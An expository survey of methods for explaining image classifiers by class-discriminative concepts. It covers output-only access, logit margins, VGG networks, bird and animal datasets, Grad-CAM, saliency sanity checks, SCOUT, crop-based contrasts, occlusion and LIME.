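# Explaining black-box image classifiers with class-discriminative concepts

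## Image classifiers, concepts and levels of access to a model

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Suppose someone sends one a photograph of a lazuli bunting, a small North American songbird with a blue head, and gets back two hundred numbers, one for each bird species on the list, with the highest for lazuli bunting. The sender can't see the network's inner workings or the pictures it was trained on. What can the sender find out about why lazuli bunting scored highest?

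The classifier's scores for one photograph show which species came second and how close it came, but not whether the decision depended on the bird's blue head, its beak or the twig under its feet. To test the head, the sender can submit a copy of the photograph with the head repainted brown. This produces two hundred new scores, and the difference between the two sets is evidence about the head's effect. Methods that explain a classifier without access to its internals build on comparisons of this kind. The methods covered here aim to explain decisions in terms of concepts, which are visual properties or parts that recur across images and that a person can recognise, such as stripes or a hooked beak.

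### Scores, probabilities and margins

In mathematical terms a classifier is a function $f: X \to \mathbb{R}^C$. It takes an image from the set $X$ of possible images and returns $C$ real numbers, one per class, and the predicted label is the class with the largest number. The last layer of a neural network first produces raw scores called logits, $z_1, \dots, z_C$, which can take any value. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities:

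$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities are all positive, add up to one, and are in the same order as the logits. For three species with logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

For the question of why one class beat another, the useful quantity is the class margin, the difference between two logits. The denominator of the softmax cancels when one probability is divided by another, so

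$$z_a - z_b = \log \frac{p_a}{p_b}.$$

This identity lets an outsider recover every margin from the probabilities, as long as the service does not round small probabilities to zero or return only the top few classes. The outsider cannot recover the logits themselves, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Probabilities on their own can mislead. If an edit to the picture raises the third logit in the example from 1 to 5, the leading species' probability drops from 0.87 to 0.47, although its logit margin over the second species is still 2. Near certainty, probabilities instead understate changes. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 looks trivial, but the odds drop from 999:1 to 99:1.

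### Four levels of access

At the lowest level of access, a classifier returns only a label. An explainer who sees only "lazuli bunting" can edit the picture to find changes that flip the label, but cannot detect smaller effects. For example, if painting out the beak cuts the margin over the next species from 5 to 0.5, the label stays the same, as it would if the beak had played no part.

When the explainer can read class scores, each edit to an image gives $C$ graded measurements, so even small effects are detectable. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) assumes this level of access, in which the explainer can query the model and read its output scores but cannot see its weights, gradients or intermediate representations. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the training data is unavailable, since companies that sell online access to a classifier seldom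 disclose it. In this setting, called output-only access, the explainer can submit images and read the class scores but cannot see the weights, gradients, feature maps or training data.

An explainer might next read feature maps. A convolutional network, the standard design for image classification through most of the 2010s, passes a picture through a series of layers. In each layer, small filters slide across the input and record how strongly they respond at every position. The grid of responses from one filter is a feature map. These grids show which patterns the network has detected and roughly where, before it combines them into a decision. An explainer can also train new components on the grids to extract concepts, as *MACE* (Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues, 2020) and *PACE* (Kamakshi, Gupta and Krishnan, 2021) do.

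Full access adds the weights, which are the numbers set during training, and makes it possible to compute gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which a score changes when a pixel or an internal value changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, whereas someone with only the scores would have to change the pixels one at a time. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) describes two well-known methods that use this access. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank reference image to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to each connection's weight and activation.

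A method's level of access depends on what the method needs in order to run. Researchers usually test output-only methods on public networks whose weights they could inspect, but the methods still count as output-only because they would run without the weights.

### What the usual labels leave open

Many terms in the literature don't specify the level of access to a model, although they sound as if they do, and "black box" is the most misleading of them. Bodria and colleagues use it for a model whose logic people cannot follow, which can include a network whose weights are all available, while Russo and colleagues use it for a model whose internals the explainer cannot access. A method "for black-box models" may therefore need anything from a list of scores to the complete network.

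Some published labels for the level of model access a method needs are hard to defend, however they are interpreted. LIME covers random segments of a picture with a neutral colour, collects the classifier's scores and fits a simple linear model to them. RISE also covers random parts of a picture and reads the scores. TCAV tests how sensitive a class is to a concept such as stripes, and Shukla (2023) notes in *CAVLI* that it depends on the model's layers and weights.

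| Method | What it reads | A label from the literature |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Class scores | Treats the model as a black box (Shukla); cannot operate in black-box settings (Carnemolla and colleagues) |
| RISE | Class scores | Model-specific (Bodria and colleagues) |
| TCAV | Internal layers and weights | Model-agnostic (Bodria and colleagues) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Activations and weights | Model-agnostic for tabular data, model-specific for images (Bodria and colleagues) |
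| MACE | Feature maps and the first dense layer | Model-agnostic (Kumar and colleagues) |
| PACE | Feature maps | Architecture-agnostic (Kamakshi and colleagues) |

Shukla and Carnemolla and colleagues disagree about LIME, and Shukla is right. Carnemolla and colleagues argue that LIME needs queries beyond class probabilities, but it can fit its linear model using only those probabilities. Their better objection is that LIME explains single images and cannot describe a whole class.

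*Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023) gives the common definition of a "post-hoc" method as one that explains a model after training, without changing its architecture or training process. LIME and TCAV both fit this definition but need different levels of access, so the term does not indicate how much access a method needs. "Architecture-agnostic" means that a method works with many network designs. MACE can attach to any convolutional layer of any trained network, but it cannot run on a service that returns only scores. Any method that reads intermediate activations needs feature-map access, regardless of the terms in its title.

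Two more distinctions concern the explanation itself. A saliency map is a heat map that scores each pixel or region of one image by its importance to the prediction. The viewer still has to work out which property of a highlighted region mattered, such as the head's colour or its outline. A concept explanation names or illustrates that property. An explanation is also either local, if it concerns one image, or global, if it concerns a whole class. A local explanation can use a concept, as in "The blue head raised the score of this photograph." The two distinctions still tend to get merged, and *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* treats "local explanation" and "saliency map" as the same thing for convolutional networks.

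### The VGG networks

Much of the evidence on concept explanations comes from VGG-16 and VGG-19, two networks that are old by the standards of the field. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced both, and they are named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, where they were built. To test how depth alone affects accuracy, Simonyan and Zisserman added layers while keeping the rest of the design constant. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers and VGG-19 has 16. Both end in three fully connected (or dense) layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the previous layer.

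All the convolutional filters are 3 by 3 pixels. Two stacked layers cover a 5-by-5 area and three cover a 7-by-7 area, as a single layer with larger filters would. If each layer has $C$ input and $C$ output channels (feature maps), three 3-by-3 layers need $27C^2$ weights, while a single 7-by-7 layer needs $49C^2$. The three layers also apply a non-linear step three times instead of once.

The input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Five pooling steps each halve the width and height by keeping the largest value in every 2-by-2 block, so the grid shrinks to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 cells a side. Meanwhile, the number of feature maps grows from 64 to 512. The last convolutional layer puts out 512 maps of 14 by 14 cells, and the last pooling step reduces them to 7 by 7. The resulting 25,088 numbers go into three dense layers with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units. The last layer has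 one unit for each class of the ImageNet challenge and is followed by a softmax.

When a 14-by-14 map is laid over the picture, each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide, which is coarse for a beak. Each cell also depends on pixels outside its own square. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a cell draws on a window of 196 by 196 pixels, which is most of the picture, and in VGG-19 the window is wider than the picture. A bright patch on the enlarged map therefore shows where the response is in the grid, but does not prove that the pixels underneath produced it.

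VGG-16 has 138 million weights and VGG-19 has 144 million. In each, about 103 million weights connect the final feature maps to the first dense layer. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) identifies the large number of weights as the design's main limitation and attributes the design's fame to its simplicity and uniform layout. In the 2014 ImageNet challenge, the VGG team came second in classification, behind GoogLeNet. Their best single network had a top-5 error of 7.0 per cent, which is the share of test pictures for which its five highest-scoring guesses did not include the correct class.

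More accurate networks soon appeared, but explanation research kept using VGG, partly because Simonyan and Zisserman had released the weights of both their networks and shown that features learned on ImageNet worked well on other image datasets. VGG also has a single path from image to score, and its last feature maps are an obvious place to extract internal activations. After some years it became the habitual choice, because readers need to compare a new method's results with earlier ones. Bodria and colleagues chose VGG-16 for their ImageNet comparison because it was among the models most used for evaluating explanations. VGG-16 also appears alongside two newer networks in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), on computer-generated birds, and in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023), on photographs of real birds.

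VGG is still not typical of classifiers now in use. A method that uses only a model's outputs can be applied to another architecture unchanged, and Russo and colleagues ran theirs on residual networks and vision transformers. A method built around VGG's last convolutional maps needs a substitute for them in a transformer, and results on VGG are weak evidence that one can be found.

### The picture collections

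Animals with Attributes 2 (AWA2) holds 37,322 images of 50 animal classes. Meta-Album's *Animals with Attributes* entry describes it as a mammal collection, so tests on AWA2 don't cover birds. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), which introduced the collection, reports an average of 746 images per class, with 100 for the mole and 1,645 for the horse. Each class also has values for 85 attributes. According to ISTA (2017), the Austrian institute that hosts the data, these values come from a table that goes back to a 1991 psychology paper. The table describes animals rather than photographs, so every zebra picture has the same entry for stripes, even one that shows only a muzzle. A tester can use the table to check whether a concept offered for "zebra" is something that zebras have and horses lack, but not whether or where it is visible in a given picture.

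Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, is much finer-grained. It has 11,788 images of 200 bird species, and for each image Caltech lists 15 part locations, 312 yes-or-no attributes and a box around the bird. The standard split has 5,994 training images, only about 30 per species, and 5,794 test images (Liu, 2026, *Rounded or Streamlined Head*). The technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, sorts the attributes into 28 groups, such as belly colour. Because each image has its own labels, a tester can check whether a region that a method identifies as "beak" lies near the marked beak. The attribute labels are noisy, however, and *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020) used a cleaned set of 112 attributes in its experiments.

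Both kinds of attribute labels describe the animal, so they cannot show what the classifier uses. For example, a network might distinguish zebras from horses by the dry grass behind them. An explanation that named the grass would then be correct but would score badly against the attribute table.

Both datasets overlap with ImageNet, on which nearly every VGG network is pretrained. Caltech warns that a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of CUB's test images. AWA2 shares classes with ImageNet, and *Zero-Shot Learning* measured how this affects the task of recognising animals absent from training. Six of the ten standard test classes were ImageNet classes, and on a new split without the overlap, one method's accuracy on AWA2 fell from 80.7 to 54.1 per cent. The overlap matters less when testing explanations, because the test concerns what a trained classifier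 responds to, regardless of which data it learned that from. It does undermine any claim that a network learned a concept from CUB or AWA2 alone.

Researchers can also test explanations on ImageNet's own bird classes. The challenge version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 for validation by Liu's count, so a bird subset has roughly 1,280 training images per class, about forty times as many as CUB. The subset's size depends on which classes the researchers pick; Kamakshi and colleagues used one that they call Imagenet-Birds. The published VGG weights already cover these classes, so a tester can explain the network without retraining it. However, each image is labelled only with a class name, not with parts or attributes, so researchers must evaluate a proposed concept using human judges or changes in the classifier's scores. They can check location with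 ImageNet-S, which according to Russo and colleagues adds object outlines for 919 of the classes.

Waterbirds is used to test whether a classifier relies on the background. Its makers cut birds out of CUB photographs, pasted them onto scenes of land or water, and grouped the 200 species into two classes, waterbird and landbird. The number of different birds it can contain is therefore limited by CUB's 11,788 photographs. In the training pictures most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a classifier can do well by using the background. CUB's vocabulary still applies to the birds themselves. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) lists nine beak types among its concepts for Waterbirds, along with colours for the wings, back and underparts. Carnemolla and colleagues use Waterbirds to see whether their method exposes the false link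 between bird and scenery. Testers know beforehand that a classifier could use this shortcut, and can measure how much it does by placing the same bird on land and on water and comparing the scores.

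## What makes a concept discriminate between classes, and why a saliency map may not

A classifier trained on Waterbirds might use water as a shortcut, ignore it, or respond to it by raising the scores of both classes equally. Water is a class-discriminative concept only if it moves the classifier towards waterbird and away from landbird. More generally, a concept can raise a class's score without favouring that class over another.

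The distinction matters more when there are many classes. A photograph of a zebra contains legs, a mane and stripes. If the legs raise the scores for zebra, horse and cow equally, they help the classifier separate hoofed animals from fish but don't explain why it chose zebra over horse.

### Measuring a concept's effect on the class margin

Let $x$ be a photograph and $x'$ the same photograph with one concept hidden. The concept's effect on the choice of class $a$ over class $b$ is the change in the class margin:

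$$\Delta_{a,b} = \big[z_a(x) - z_b(x)\big] - \big[z_a(x') - z_b(x')\big] = \ln\frac{p_a(x)}{p_b(x)} - \ln\frac{p_a(x')}{p_b(x')}$$

A positive value means the concept favours $a$ over $b$ in this photograph. The right-hand side contains only probabilities, so measuring the value requires only the classifier's outputs.

Suppose a classifier gives a zebra photograph logits of 6 for zebra, 4 for horse and 1 for cow. The table shows what three invented edits might do.

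| Hidden part | Logits (zebra, horse, cow) | Probabilities | Zebra–horse margin | Zebra–cow margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 4, 1 | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006 | 2 | 5 |
| Legs | 5, 3, 0 | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006 | 2 | 5 |
| Mane | 4, 2, 1 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 2 | 3 |
| Stripes | 3, 4.5, 1 | 0.178, 0.798, 0.024 | −1.5 | 2 |

Hiding the legs lowers the zebra, horse and cow logits by the same amount, so no probability or margin changes. Hiding the stripes moves the zebra–horse margin from 2 to −1.5, so the classifier predicts horse. The stripes therefore add 3.5 to the zebra–horse margin. The mane adds 2 to the zebra–cow margin but nothing to the zebra–horse margin, so we need to specify the rival class when we call a concept discriminative.

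Someone who sees only the probabilities cannot tell that the legs had any effect, or how much the stripes changed each class's logit. In the table, the zebra logit falls by 3 and the horse logit rises by 0.5. Logits of 2.5, 4 and 0.5 would give the same probabilities, but then the zebra logit would have fallen by 3.5 and the horse logit would not have changed.

Effects on different pairs also add up: $\Delta_{a,c} = \Delta_{a,b} + \Delta_{b,c}$. For the stripes, the zebra–cow effect of 3 is the zebra–horse effect of 3.5 plus the horse–cow effect of −0.5. For each edit, 199 numbers therefore determine the effects on all 19,900 pairs of CUB's 200 species.

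All of this applies only to one photograph and one way of hiding the concept. Covering the stripes with a grey patch also adds a new feature to the image, and the classifier may respond to that. A claim about zebras in general needs many photographs, and opposite effects in different photographs can cancel out in the average.

### Where the evidence lies, and what it is

A saliency map usually explains the score for one class without comparing it to another specific class. It also doesn't show which property of a highlighted region mattered. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, call this a fundamental problem with heat maps. For example, a person may see a zebra's stripes in a highlighted area while the network responds to the outline of the belly.

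The bright area of a saliency map is often too large to help. Wang and Vasconcelos (2020) observe in *SCOUT* that heat maps work well when an object sits in a large background, but often cover the whole object when it fills the picture. Their example is a cardinal that the classifier has to distinguish from a summer tanager, another red songbird. The heat maps for the two species both cover much of the bird, so someone who already knows that the picture shows a red bird learns little from either.

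Some saliency maps barely change when the user asks about a different class. Guided backpropagation is the best-known example. It computes the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels, setting negative values to zero as it passes back through each ReLU, the non-linear step that replaces negative activations with zero. The resulting maps are crisp, but Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" looked very similar to the map for "dog".

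### The Grad-CAM study of class discrimination

Grad-CAM was an attempt to fix this. It works on the feature maps $A^k$ of a late convolutional layer and weights each one by the average gradient of the class logit over the map's $Z$ cells:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result $L^c$ is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells for VGG-16. To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged it, multiplied it by the guided backpropagation picture, and called the combination Guided Grad-CAM. Both versions require full access to the model because they use its feature maps and gradients.

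They tested whether people could tell which class a visualisation belonged to. They took photographs containing exactly two labelled categories from the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection, and used VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to produce a separate visualisation for each category. Forty-three online workers had to pick which of the two categories each visualisation represented. The test applied four visualisation techniques to 90 image-category pairs, and each of the 360 resulting pictures received nine ratings.

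Workers picked the right category in 61.23 per cent of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and in 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation. Deconvolution, a related gradient method that produces less attractive pictures, scored 53.33 per cent. Guessing between two categories would give 50 per cent, so guided backpropagation did not help workers identify the class. Even with Guided Grad-CAM, nearly four in ten answers were wrong.

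The task was also easier than choosing between zebra and horse. When a photograph contains a cat and a dog, a map can discriminate by highlighting the right animal, but in a photograph of a zebra, the evidence for zebra and horse lies on the same animal. In VGG-16, Grad-CAM combines the same 512 feature maps to produce the maps for both classes, and only the weights $\alpha_k^c$ depend on the class. If the weights for two classes are similar, the maps will be too.

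Another experiment in the same paper shows a different limit. A Grad-CAM map locates evidence for a class but doesn't show whether that evidence outweighs the evidence for rival classes. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog, in ways a person can't see, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about $10^{-20}$. Grad-CAM's map for "boxer" still picked out the dog, which they present as a sign of robustness. But the logit for "airliner" was now about 46 higher than the logit for "boxer", and nothing in the boxer map would lead a viewer to suspect it.

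### Randomisation tests and the dispute over them

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* whether a saliency map depends on the trained network at all. An edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in brightness, uses no network or training data, yet its output can look much like a saliency map. A viewer who recognises a bird in the outlines may mistake them for an explanation of the network's prediction.

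In their first test, they destroyed what Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, had learned by replacing its weights with random values, starting at the output and working down through 17 blocks of layers. At each stage they recomputed the saliency maps and compared them with the originals. A map that depends on the learned weights should change a good deal. They also randomised individual layers, and repeated the test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

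In the second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which had nothing to do with the pictures. They continued training until the network had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels, but it did no better than chance on new pictures. They compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. For a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, guided backpropagation produced virtually the same picture with trained weights as with entirely random ones. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. On a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape remained visible after the weights in several blocks had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost immediately.

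In a network with one convolutional layer, a gradient saliency map shows the edges in a picture even if the filters are random. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the neighbouring ReLU units are active. Uniform areas of the picture produce the same pattern of active units throughout, and so the same gradient, while an edge produces a different pattern and so a different gradient.

Selvaraju and colleagues had pointed to the stripes in their Guided Grad-CAM picture of a tiger cat as a feature that matters for predicting that kind of cat. In such a picture, Grad-CAM selects the animal and guided backpropagation supplies the fine detail. Since stripes consist of edges, they might well have appeared whether or not the network used them to choose tiger cat. Guided Grad-CAM did best in the study with online workers but failed the randomisation tests, which is possible because the study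 and the tests measure different things.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) accepted the principle but challenged the conclusions, arguing that the choice of pictures had biased the result. If a picture contains a single digit on a blank background, a random network and a trained one may both give maps that highlight the digit, and for the trained network that is the right answer. They built tasks in which the right answer would differ. In one, each picture contained a digit, sometimes modified by an added shape, and one network learned to classify the digit while another learned to classify the modification. In another, they paired photographs, such as an espresso with a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. The guided backpropagation maps now highlighted the relevant object and differed from those of a random network.

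Yona and Greenfeld's examples refute the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. The examples don't show that it can separate two similar classes, because the relevant and irrelevant evidence was again in different places. They concluded that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to choose between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the scoring. One of the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

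$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps in a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. Two maps of random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to the minimum and they pass with excellent marks. A noisy method can therefore beat a better one. Plain gradients in ReLU networks are noisy in roughly this way.

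Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of a network's behaviour in place. They kept VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12 and randomised the rest. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. In their own test, they replaced regions with blurred copies and recorded the change in the class score. Guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, reversing the order from the randomisation tests.

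Failing a randomisation test is therefore a reason to suspect a map, but does not prove that the map is worthless, and passing shows even less. The test is still in use, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies it to the maps of a new transformer design. The test also does not show whether a map discriminates between zebra and horse, because it compares maps from two networks rather than maps for two classes within one network. A map could change completely when the weights are randomised and still look the same for both classes.

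### SCOUT: why this species and not that one

Wang and Vasconcelos built the rival class into the explanation. Their "discriminant explanation" is a heat map of the regions that are informative about the predicted class $a$ but not about a rival $b$ that the user chooses. At each location it multiplies three quantities:

$$d = \mathbf{a}(h_a)\cdot\bar{\mathbf{a}}(h_b)\cdot\mathbf{a}(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}(h_a)$ is the ordinary attribution map for class $a$, and $\bar{\mathbf{a}}(h_b)$ is the map for $b$ with its values inverted, so that it is high where $b$ receives little support. The last factor is an attribution map for $s$, a measure of the classifier's confidence. It is meant to sharpen the result, since the maps for two similar species overlap on most of the bird. SCOUT then repeats the calculation on a photograph of the other species with the roles reversed. When SCOUT compares a Laysan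 albatross with a sooty albatross, the two highlighted regions fall on the throat and bill, which are white and yellow in one species and black in the other.

SCOUT needs full access to the classifier because it uses activations and gradients. The best-performing version takes its confidence score from an additional network trained alongside the classifier, so it isn't strictly post-hoc. Simpler versions derive the confidence score from the classifier's own probabilities.

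The main tests used CUB, with explanations for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network. Wang and Vasconcelos used the attribute labels to find which parts differ most between each pair of species, and checked whether the highlighted region contained those parts. They simulated beginners by choosing the rival at random, and experts by using the species that AlexNet predicted, which tends to resemble the right one. Discriminant maps beat ordinary attribution maps in both settings, with a larger margin for simulated experts.

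SCOUT was more precise and faster than an earlier method by Goyal and colleagues, which searches exhaustively for matching features in two photographs. On VGG-16, SCOUT's precision was 0.84 for random rivals and 0.64 for similar ones, compared with 0.76 and 0.56 for the earlier method. SCOUT processed about 26 images a second, while the exhaustive search took 50 seconds per image. However, the answer key counted the most dissimilar 80 per cent of all combinations of part and species pair as correct, so a region placed on an arbitrary part of the bird should score around 0.8 when the rival is random, only slightly below SCOUT's 0.84.

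A teaching experiment tested SCOUT's regions on two warblers that colour alone does not separate. All the participants chose "Don't know" in a first test. Those who then studied ten pairs of photographs with everything outside SCOUT's regions darkened classified 95 per cent of the birds correctly in a second test, compared with 77 per cent for people who studied the whole pictures and 60 per cent for people who saw random regions. The regions help people to tell the species apart, but neither this experiment nor the comparison with CUB's labels shows whether VGG-16 or ResNet-50 tells them apart in the same way. Testing that would require editing the regions and measuring the margin.

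### Contrasting two classes with image crops

Herdt and Otero Baguer replace the heat map with example crops, so the user can see what the network may be responding to as well as where. To explain a single class, they collect about 500 images that the network assigns to it and record the activations in a late layer. They weight each location by its contribution to the class and discard locations that count against it. They then reduce the activations to four concepts using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by combinations of a few non-negative patterns. Finally, they search 11.5 million crops of training images for the best matches to each concept.

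They check the explanation by stacking one crop for each of the four concepts into a single picture and submitting it to the network. In the stricter version, they use only crops that the network does not assign to the class individually. For basketball, the network classified the four separate crops as a jack-o'-lantern, a volleyball, another volleyball and a horizontal bar, but labelled the combined picture a basketball with a probability of 0.96. The strict test succeeded for 911 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on ResNet-50.

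That number supports the explanations of single classes, since it means the four crops together are usually enough for the classifier to predict the class. It doesn't measure which crops favour that class over a particular rival. For example, the Alaskan malamute is a sled dog that closely resembles the Siberian husky. A version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial edits gave the picture built from the malamute's four concepts a probability of 0.42 for husky and 0.26 for malamute. Most of the crops for both breeds showed dog faces.

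For such pairs, the method trains a linear classifier to separate activations that support one class from those that support the other. It keeps the activations on the malamute side of the boundary, gives more weight to those further from it, and extracts four new concepts. The combined picture now scores 0.81 for malamute, and three of the four concepts show grass.

Herdt and Otero Baguer tested whether grass shifts the network's prediction towards malamute by pasting patches into 128 images that the network had classified as huskies. The last column is the ratio of the two average probabilities.

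| Patch | Husky | Malamute | Husky : malamute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.165 | 0.080 | 2.06 |
| Black | 0.143 | 0.071 | 2.01 |
| Grass | 0.117 | 0.100 | 1.17 |
| Tail | 0.162 | 0.155 | 1.05 |
| Dog's head | 0.444 | 0.325 | 1.37 |

A black patch leaves the ratio almost unchanged, so covering part of the picture does not explain the effect of the grass. The dog's head raises both probabilities. Husky gains more in absolute terms, but the ratio still moves towards malamute, so anyone who looked only at the husky score would wrongly conclude that the head is evidence for husky. These are ratios of averages, which can differ from the average change in the margin across images, but they are much closer to the quantity of interest than either column alone.

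Herdt and Otero Baguer's larger test of the contrast is less informative. They moved a network's internal activations from one class towards another along the direction found by the linear classifier, and the average probability of the target class rose from 0.000 to 0.995. But the calculation from the layer they used to the logits is linear, so a large enough move in any direction that raises the target's logit more than any other class's must bring the target's probability close to 1. The target classes were also chosen at random, and few random pairs are as similar as husky and malamute.

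Finding the concepts takes full access and a large stock of images. Testing them by pasting in a patch takes only class probabilities.

### When saliency maps do discriminate

A saliency map can still help compare classes. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to produce a separate mask for every class in one pass, and obtains distinct masks for VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Although the subtitle refers to "Black Box Attributions", the training needs gradients through the classifier as well as its training images and labels. The second network learns to keep what the classifier needs and remove everything else that would reveal the class. This separates a person from a horse in the same photograph, but for a lone zebra, a mask that removes every cue may have to cover most of the animal.

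A map can also explain the margin directly. Since the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, replacing $z_c$ in Grad-CAM with $z_a - z_b$ gives each feature map the weight $\alpha_k^a - \alpha_k^b$, and support that the two classes share cancels out. The gradient of a probability already contains such contrasts:

$$\nabla p_a = p_a \sum_j p_j\,\nabla(z_a - z_j)$$

Each rival class contributes to the gradient map of a class probability in proportion to its own probability. In the zebra example, horse has about twenty times the weight of cow, so the map of the zebra probability is nearly a map of zebra against horse. A gradient map of the zebra logit does not compare zebra with any other class, so two maps labelled "zebra" can show different things. Methods that mask regions and read only the scores, such as LIME and RISE, can also track the margin instead of a single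 class score.

When a classifier has only two classes, each has a single rival, and an ordinary saliency map may be enough to help find what separates them. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses and found that Grad-CAM's maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The maps gave only the location, so the researchers had to infer the concept, gender, themselves. To check it, they counted the training pictures and found that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 per cent.

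Non-discriminative concepts can be worth reporting too. Concept extractors such as ConceptSHAP and SCE find concepts that several animal classes share, and a shared concept may be why zebra and horse both outrank cow. In the example above, the mane accounts for 2 of zebra's 5-point lead over cow. An explanation of the zebra score would be incomplete without the mane, even though it would be wrong to list the mane as a reason for choosing zebra over horse, since it contributes nothing to that difference.

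## Masking image regions and reading the scores

In the zebra example, we already knew which part of the picture to hide, but usually nobody does. The oldest output-only methods hide many regions, one after another or in random combinations, and use the changes in the scores to estimate how much each region matters.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 published methods work by removing parts of the input, and that they differ only in how they remove a part, which output they examine, and how they summarise the results. They connected the approach to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in everything but one circumstance. This comparison is difficult with images because a hidden region has to be replaced by something.

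### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability that an eight-layer convolutional network assigned to the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. They also mapped the top label at each position, which became "tennis ball" when the square covered the face and left the ball visible. This second map is a simple contrastive explanation, since it shows which class the network predicts instead when a region is hidden.

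Another of their examples shows why it's worth measuring the output even when the internals are available. For a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

Occlusion needs one query per position. A 64-by-64-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has 21 positions in each direction on a 224-by-224 picture, or 441 in total. The size of the square matters because a small one can't cover all of a zebra's stripes and a large one can't separate a bird's beak from its eye. Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears twice. If either of two eyes is enough for the classifier, neither will appear to matter when they are covered one at a time.

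### LIME

LIME hides several regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the picture into $d$ superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. A list $z$ of ones and zeros records which patches are visible. For each sample, LIME picks at random how many patches to keep and which ones, greys out the rest and queries the classifier. It then fits a linear function to the scores:

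$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z_i, \qquad \min_w \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,\,x_z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $x_z$ is the masked picture, $f$ is the score of the class being explained, and $D$ is the distance between the masked picture and the original. The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to pictures with little hidden, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as $D$ grows. Each $w_i$ estimates how much patch $i$ adds to the score. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a limited number of patches with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak weights to zero. The linear function is a surrogate for the classifier only on variations of this one picture.

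Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on Google's Inception network, using a picture whose top predicted classes were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). The guitar was acoustic, and they attributed the mistake to the fretboard, which LIME had highlighted for "electric guitar". But acoustic guitars have fretboards too, and LIME had explained each class separately. Fitting the linear function to the margin between the two classes would show whether the fretboard favours electric over acoustic guitar.

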